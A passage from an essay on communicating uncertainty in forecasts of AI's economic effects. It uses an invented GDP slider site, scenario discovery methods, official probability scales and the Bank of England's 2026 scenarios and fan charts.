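The marks also add clutter. The Centre for Future Generations puts each scenario's assumptions in a separate section, which keeps the stories easier to read, but only readers who open that section will see the assumptions.

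### Limits and ranges

The old band had no upper limit. The formula reaches a GDP of 150 when capability grows by about 43% a year, and 197 when it grows by 100%, the highest rate in the builder's data. The new "rapid" band therefore runs from 150 to 197, and the site prints both numbers beside the word. The band is still wide. It ranges from growth of 4.1% a year, which doubles the economy in 17 years, to 7%, which doubles it in 10.

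The experiment by Budescu and colleagues is good evidence for printing numbers beside probability words, but only indirect evidence for printing them beside "rapid", which describes speed. Exact limits also create sudden jumps between labels. If a user moves the slider from 42% to 43%, GDP rises from 149.5 to 150.2 and the label changes from "moderate" to "rapid", so the site should make the number more prominent than the label.

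A single result also needs a range. Suppose the builder checks the formula against past ten-year periods and finds that, nine times out of ten, actual growth was within 1.5 percentage points a year of the calculated figure. With the slider at 45%, the range would be 2.75% to 5.75% growth a year, or a GDP of 131 to 175. That covers nearly all of "moderate" and about half of "rapid", so showing only the label would overstate the formula's precision.

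Giving ranges reduced trust only slightly in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, but readers may find a range this wide useless. The range is also reliable only if the formula's future errors resemble its past ones.

### A class for everything else

With these limits, results below 122 and above 197 have no label. The formula can't produce the low ones, and the builder's data don't support the high ones. A "none of these" class covers both, including the war or banking crisis that holds GDP at 105 while AI improves quickly. Suppose that 40 economists give these probabilities:

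| GDP after ten years | Class | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 122 | None of these | 30% |
| 122 to 130 | Slow | 30% |
| 130 to 150 | Moderate | 30% |
| 150 to 197 | Rapid | 8% |
| Above 197 | None of these | 2% |

The three labelled bands cover only 68% of what this panel expects. The old site had no "other" class, so it would not have shown the remaining 32%.

Bouchard's objection to the LEAP survey and the OECD's admission that its set was incomplete both show the need for a "none of these" class. It is less certain that people can estimate its probability. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people lists of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several common reasons, people moved far too little probability to "all other problems". The builder should therefore ask the panel about each end of the range separately and give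 examples, such as a long recession. The class also makes the forecast somewhat less useful, because a ministry can't plan for "none of these" and can only test its plan at a few values, such as 105 and 250.

### Whose likelihood, and from when

The 8% needs a note on who gave it, when, and in answer to what question. The builder can't reuse the 14% that Karger and colleagues obtained for their "rapid" band, because that band describes what AI can do in 2030 and this one describes GDP in ten years. The probability also depends heavily on who is on the panel, as the gap between LEAP's economists and those in the main study showed.

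A user could also misread the 8% as the chance of the result on the screen. Someone who sets the slider to 45% has assumed a rate of AI progress, but the panel's figure is not based on any assumed rate.

Eliciting good numbers takes a lot of time, as the economists' eight-hour survey showed. A builder who can't run a panel, or who agrees with the climate researchers who declined to give probabilities, can print "Nobody has estimated how likely this is" so that readers at least know the label is not an estimate.

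Adding dates is among the best-supported steps here, because the UK government's 2023 scenarios went out of date so quickly. GO-Science wants departments to use its scenarios as a "shared baseline", so an old version can mislead many of them at once. The invented site needs one date for the formula and another for the panel. It should also name an event after which the band should no longer be used, such as a year in which capability grows by more than 100%. The builder then has to watch for that event and keep old versions online.

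### When the slider goes too far

For capability growth of 300% a year, the old site returned a GDP of 481 and the label "rapid". The new one gives no label and shows a warning: "We tested this formula for capability growth of 0% to 100% a year. We do not know what happens at 300%." The warning is justified because no data support the number, though this is a logical argument and not an experimental result. Without such a warning, results can mislead, as when Hobbs and colleagues printed "more than 1 month" for four kinds of task for which their formula had no answer.

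The warning is least helpful to users who expect the most from AI, and they may take it as a sign that the builder rejects their view. The site could show them two results, labelled as experiments rather than forecasts. GDP would be 197 if capability above 100% added no further growth, and 481 if the straight line continued. The gap between these figures shows how much the result depends on the untested part of the line.

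With all the changes, the "rapid" band looks like this:

| Part | What the site shows with the slider at 45% | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | GDP of 150 to 197 in ten years, if GDP today is 100 | Builder's definition |
| Inputs | Capability growth of 43% to 100% a year | Calculated |
| Your result | 152, with a range of 131 to 175 based on past errors | Calculated |
| Likelihood of the band | 8%, the average of 40 economists asked in October 2026 | Elicited |
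| None of these | 32%, from the same economists | Elicited |
| Jobs | This site does not calculate jobs or wages | Not modelled |
| Comparison | Few rich countries have grown this fast for a decade | Written |
| Version | December 2026; void if capability grows by more than 100% in a year | – |

This description has eight rows, up from one sentence in the old version, so the builder would have to hide some of them on a small screen. The result, its range and the band's likelihood should stay visible because they are the most likely to change a decision. The line about jobs should stay too, since visitors who came to learn about unemployment would otherwise try to infer it from the GDP figure.

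### Finding the bands with a model

The limits of 130 and 150 still have no justification except that they are round numbers. Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert of RAND set out in the 2010 paper *Thinking inside the box*, ties the limits to a decision. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009) describes the method as using algorithms to find the future conditions that may make a policy's results unacceptable, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

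Suppose the site gets a second slider, for the share of firms that use AI. Yearly GDP growth is now 2% plus one twentieth of capability growth, multiplied by that share. A ministry has a plan for the electricity grid that works as long as GDP stays below 150. The builder runs the model 10,000 times, spreading both inputs evenly between 0% and 100%, and the plan fails in about 2,090 runs.

An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the failures. TMIP-EMAT, a set of software tools for exploring transport models, uses a common algorithm that starts with a box containing all the runs. The algorithm tries cutting a slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, keeps the cut that does most to concentrate the failures, and repeats the process on the smaller box.

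Coverage and density measure how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs above 50% | 2,500 | 1,980 | 1,980 / 2,090 = 95% | 1,980 / 2,500 = 79% |
| Both inputs above two-thirds | 1,111 | 1,111 | 1,111 / 2,090 = 53% | 1,111 / 1,111 = 100% |

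The larger box leaves out few failures but includes about 520 runs in which the plan works. The smaller box contains only failures but leaves out almost half of all failures. A planner who most fears a blackout would choose the larger box, while one who needs a clear signal to start building power stations might prefer the smaller.

Real boxes can be harder to explain. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial modelled on Bryant and Lempert's work, analyses 882 runs, 89 of them of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But it sets limits on six inputs, and few people could remember a scenario with six conditions. Analysts therefore compare several boxes and may accept a lower density to get a shorter description.

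*Scenario discovery*, an online guide from Uncertain Futures, lists uses of the method in climate policy and water management. In one, planners working on California's 2013 water plan used a scenario found this way to test other strategies for the Central Valley.

The method has limits that more runs won't remove. The builder spread the inputs evenly instead of according to how likely they are, so 2,090 failures in 10,000 runs do not mean a 21% chance of failure. Straight-sided boxes also fit a curved boundary badly. For example, the plan fails when capability grows by 95% and 47% of firms use AI, but that combination is outside both boxes.

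The algorithm's main limitation is that it can find only failures the model can produce. The formula does not include droughts that shut power stations, so the algorithm would never find one. Scenario discovery could show which inputs to Anthropic's model push unemployment above 10%, and how much that result depends on how fast wages adjust, but it could not find a slump caused by weak demand because the model leaves that out. The UK government's AI scenarios have no equations to run, so its analysts would have to build a model first.

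### What official scales mean by "likely"

Climate scientists and intelligence agencies have long had to express probabilities in words, and have defined what the words mean. The IPCC's guidance to its authors dates from 2010. The American scale comes from a 2015 directive by the Director of National Intelligence, and British intelligence analysts use the Probability Yardstick. The table applies all three scales to the invented panel's 8%, to two of the economists' real probabilities for AI progress, and to a chance of 60%.

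| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (invented "rapid" band) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No term |
| 14% (economists' "rapid") | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 47% (economists' "moderate") | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance | Realistic possibility |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely | Likely |

The British scale has gaps between its terms, and 8% falls into one. Scales also differ, so a reader who has learned one would misread another. That is a good reason for a tool to print the number, with or without a word.

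The IPCC and the American directive also separate likelihood from confidence, which describes how well founded a judgement is. The IPCC rates confidence by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and can give a confidence level when there is too little evidence for a probability. AI scenario writers who reject percentages could do the same. Readers would learn more from "low confidence" than from "plausible", as long as they don't take it to mean "unlikely". To avoid that confusion, the American directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

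The UK government published the *Aqua Book*, its guide to models and sound analysis, in 2015, after mistakes in a rail franchise competition forced ministers to cancel it. Its guidance on uncertainty distinguishes chance variation, gaps in knowledge and things nobody has thought of. For the invented site, ordinary recessions are chance variation, and the builder's "one twentieth" is a gap in knowledge, since the true figure could be a tenth or a fiftieth. Analysts can use past errors and alternative formulas to estimate a range for both. They can't do this for an event nobody has imagined, so they have to state in words that the range leaves it out.

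### The Bank of England's fans and scenarios

The Bank of England has tried several of these methods on forecasts that the public can check within months. For many years it published a most likely path for inflation and growth, surrounded by a "fan" of bands shaded by probability. In 2023, after large forecast errors, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how it makes forecasts.

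According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, Bernanke concluded that the fan charts "should be eliminated" because they had weak conceptual foundations and the public paid them little attention. He wanted less emphasis on the central forecast and more use of scenarios. City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform* reported that he thought scenarios would tell the public more about the reasons for policy and the risks to the forecast. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations. But in *The Bernanke Review*, a set of responses collected by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that scenario-based guidance might raise the extra return investors demand for holding UK assets.

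The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2025) had a central projection and two scenarios for the main risks, one in which inflation proved hard to bring down and one in which demand was weak. After a war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) dropped the central projection and published three scenarios.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
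|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed:** oil price, peak and end | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
| **Assumed:** knock-on effects on wages and prices | None | Modest | Strong |
| **Result:** peak inflation | A little over 3.5% | A little over 3.5% | Over 6% |
| **Result:** inflation after three years | A little below 2% | Close to 2% | About 2.5% |

The Bank listed its assumptions in a separate table, so readers could see what it had put into each scenario. Labelling the scenarios with letters also avoids the problems of a word like "extreme". The Bank did not give the scenarios likelihoods, but the nine members of the committee that sets interest rates supplied their own in the minutes (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026*, 2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor, put most weight on a version of B with slightly smaller knock-on effects, and some on C. Dave Ramsden weighted A and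 B equally. Megan Greene thought inflation might end up between B and C, and Catherine Mann expected larger knock-on effects than those in the scenarios.

Readers could see who held each view and when, but no member gave a percentage, so nobody could combine the views or score them later. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* reported that Bailey considered scenario B the "most likely outcome" but left out his adjustment. It also said that around half of the other seven members who voted to hold rates put most weight on B. In the minutes, only Sarah Breeden and Clare Lombardelli clearly favoured it.

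The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2026) record that senior staff from investment firms, meeting in May, viewed the scenarios favourably given the uncertainty. Unlike most people, these professionals have the time and training to read nine members' paragraphs.

One of the nine members, Taylor (2026), soon argued in *Central reservations* for bringing the central forecast back. He said that every scenario departs from some central case, whether or not the Bank publishes it, and that others will supply a central view if the Bank doesn't. He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member, that people may mistake the middle of three scenarios for the central one. Taylor suggested adding guidance on probabilities.

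His speech gave one such figure. Bank staff had set energy prices in scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options prices, which means about a one-in-20 implied chance of higher energy prices. The April report had said only that the prices were in the "upper tail". The figure applies only to energy prices, one of the scenario's inputs, not to C as a whole.

Three energy paths and three strengths of knock-on effect make nine combinations. The Bank had published only the three in which both rise together, so a reader of scenarios A, B and C could not separate the effects of the two. Taylor also plotted all nine. The size of the energy shock explained most of the differences in the first year, while the strength of the knock-on effects mattered mainly in the second and third years.

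The Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back the central projection, with a milder and a more adverse scenario. It warned that the three were "neither all-encompassing" nor a picture of all the risks. The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again has a central projection and two scenarios. It also has fan charts, which Bernanke had recommended eliminating more than two years earlier.

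The committee used to tilt the fans to show which way it thought the risks lay, but it no longer does. Staff now set the width using only the Bank's own forecast errors since 2004, much as the builder of the invented site did with past growth. They expect the outcome to fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100. Outsiders can check this calculated range, but it has two drawbacks. Staff left out the errors from the pandemic, so the 90% assumes that nothing similar happens. The fan also can't show that the Bank's two scenarios are lopsided, with the larger gap on the side of higher inflation. For the end of 2027, inflation is 4.0% in the central projection, 3.6% in the weaker-demand scenario and 5.5% in the adverse one. The risk of higher inflation therefore appears only in a scenario that has no probability attached.

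The Bank's 2026 forecasts also show how quickly a scenario can become outdated. Its central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 rose from 2.1% in July to 4.0% in November. The November projection has inflation peaking at around 5% in mid-2027, between the peaks of April's scenarios B and C, where Greene had thought it might go.

Recording the inputs helps explain such misses. Taylor reports that when the Bank examined its largest recent error, for late 2022, much of it came from energy prices and other global costs that nobody had foreseen. Staff found this by rerunning their 2021 models with the actual prices. In ten years, the builder of the invented site could likewise put the actual growth in capability into the formula to see whether the slider setting or the formula was wrong. But the Bank can learn its usual error from more than 20 years of quarterly forecasts, while a ten-year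 forecast of AI's effect on GDP won't have its first result until 2036.
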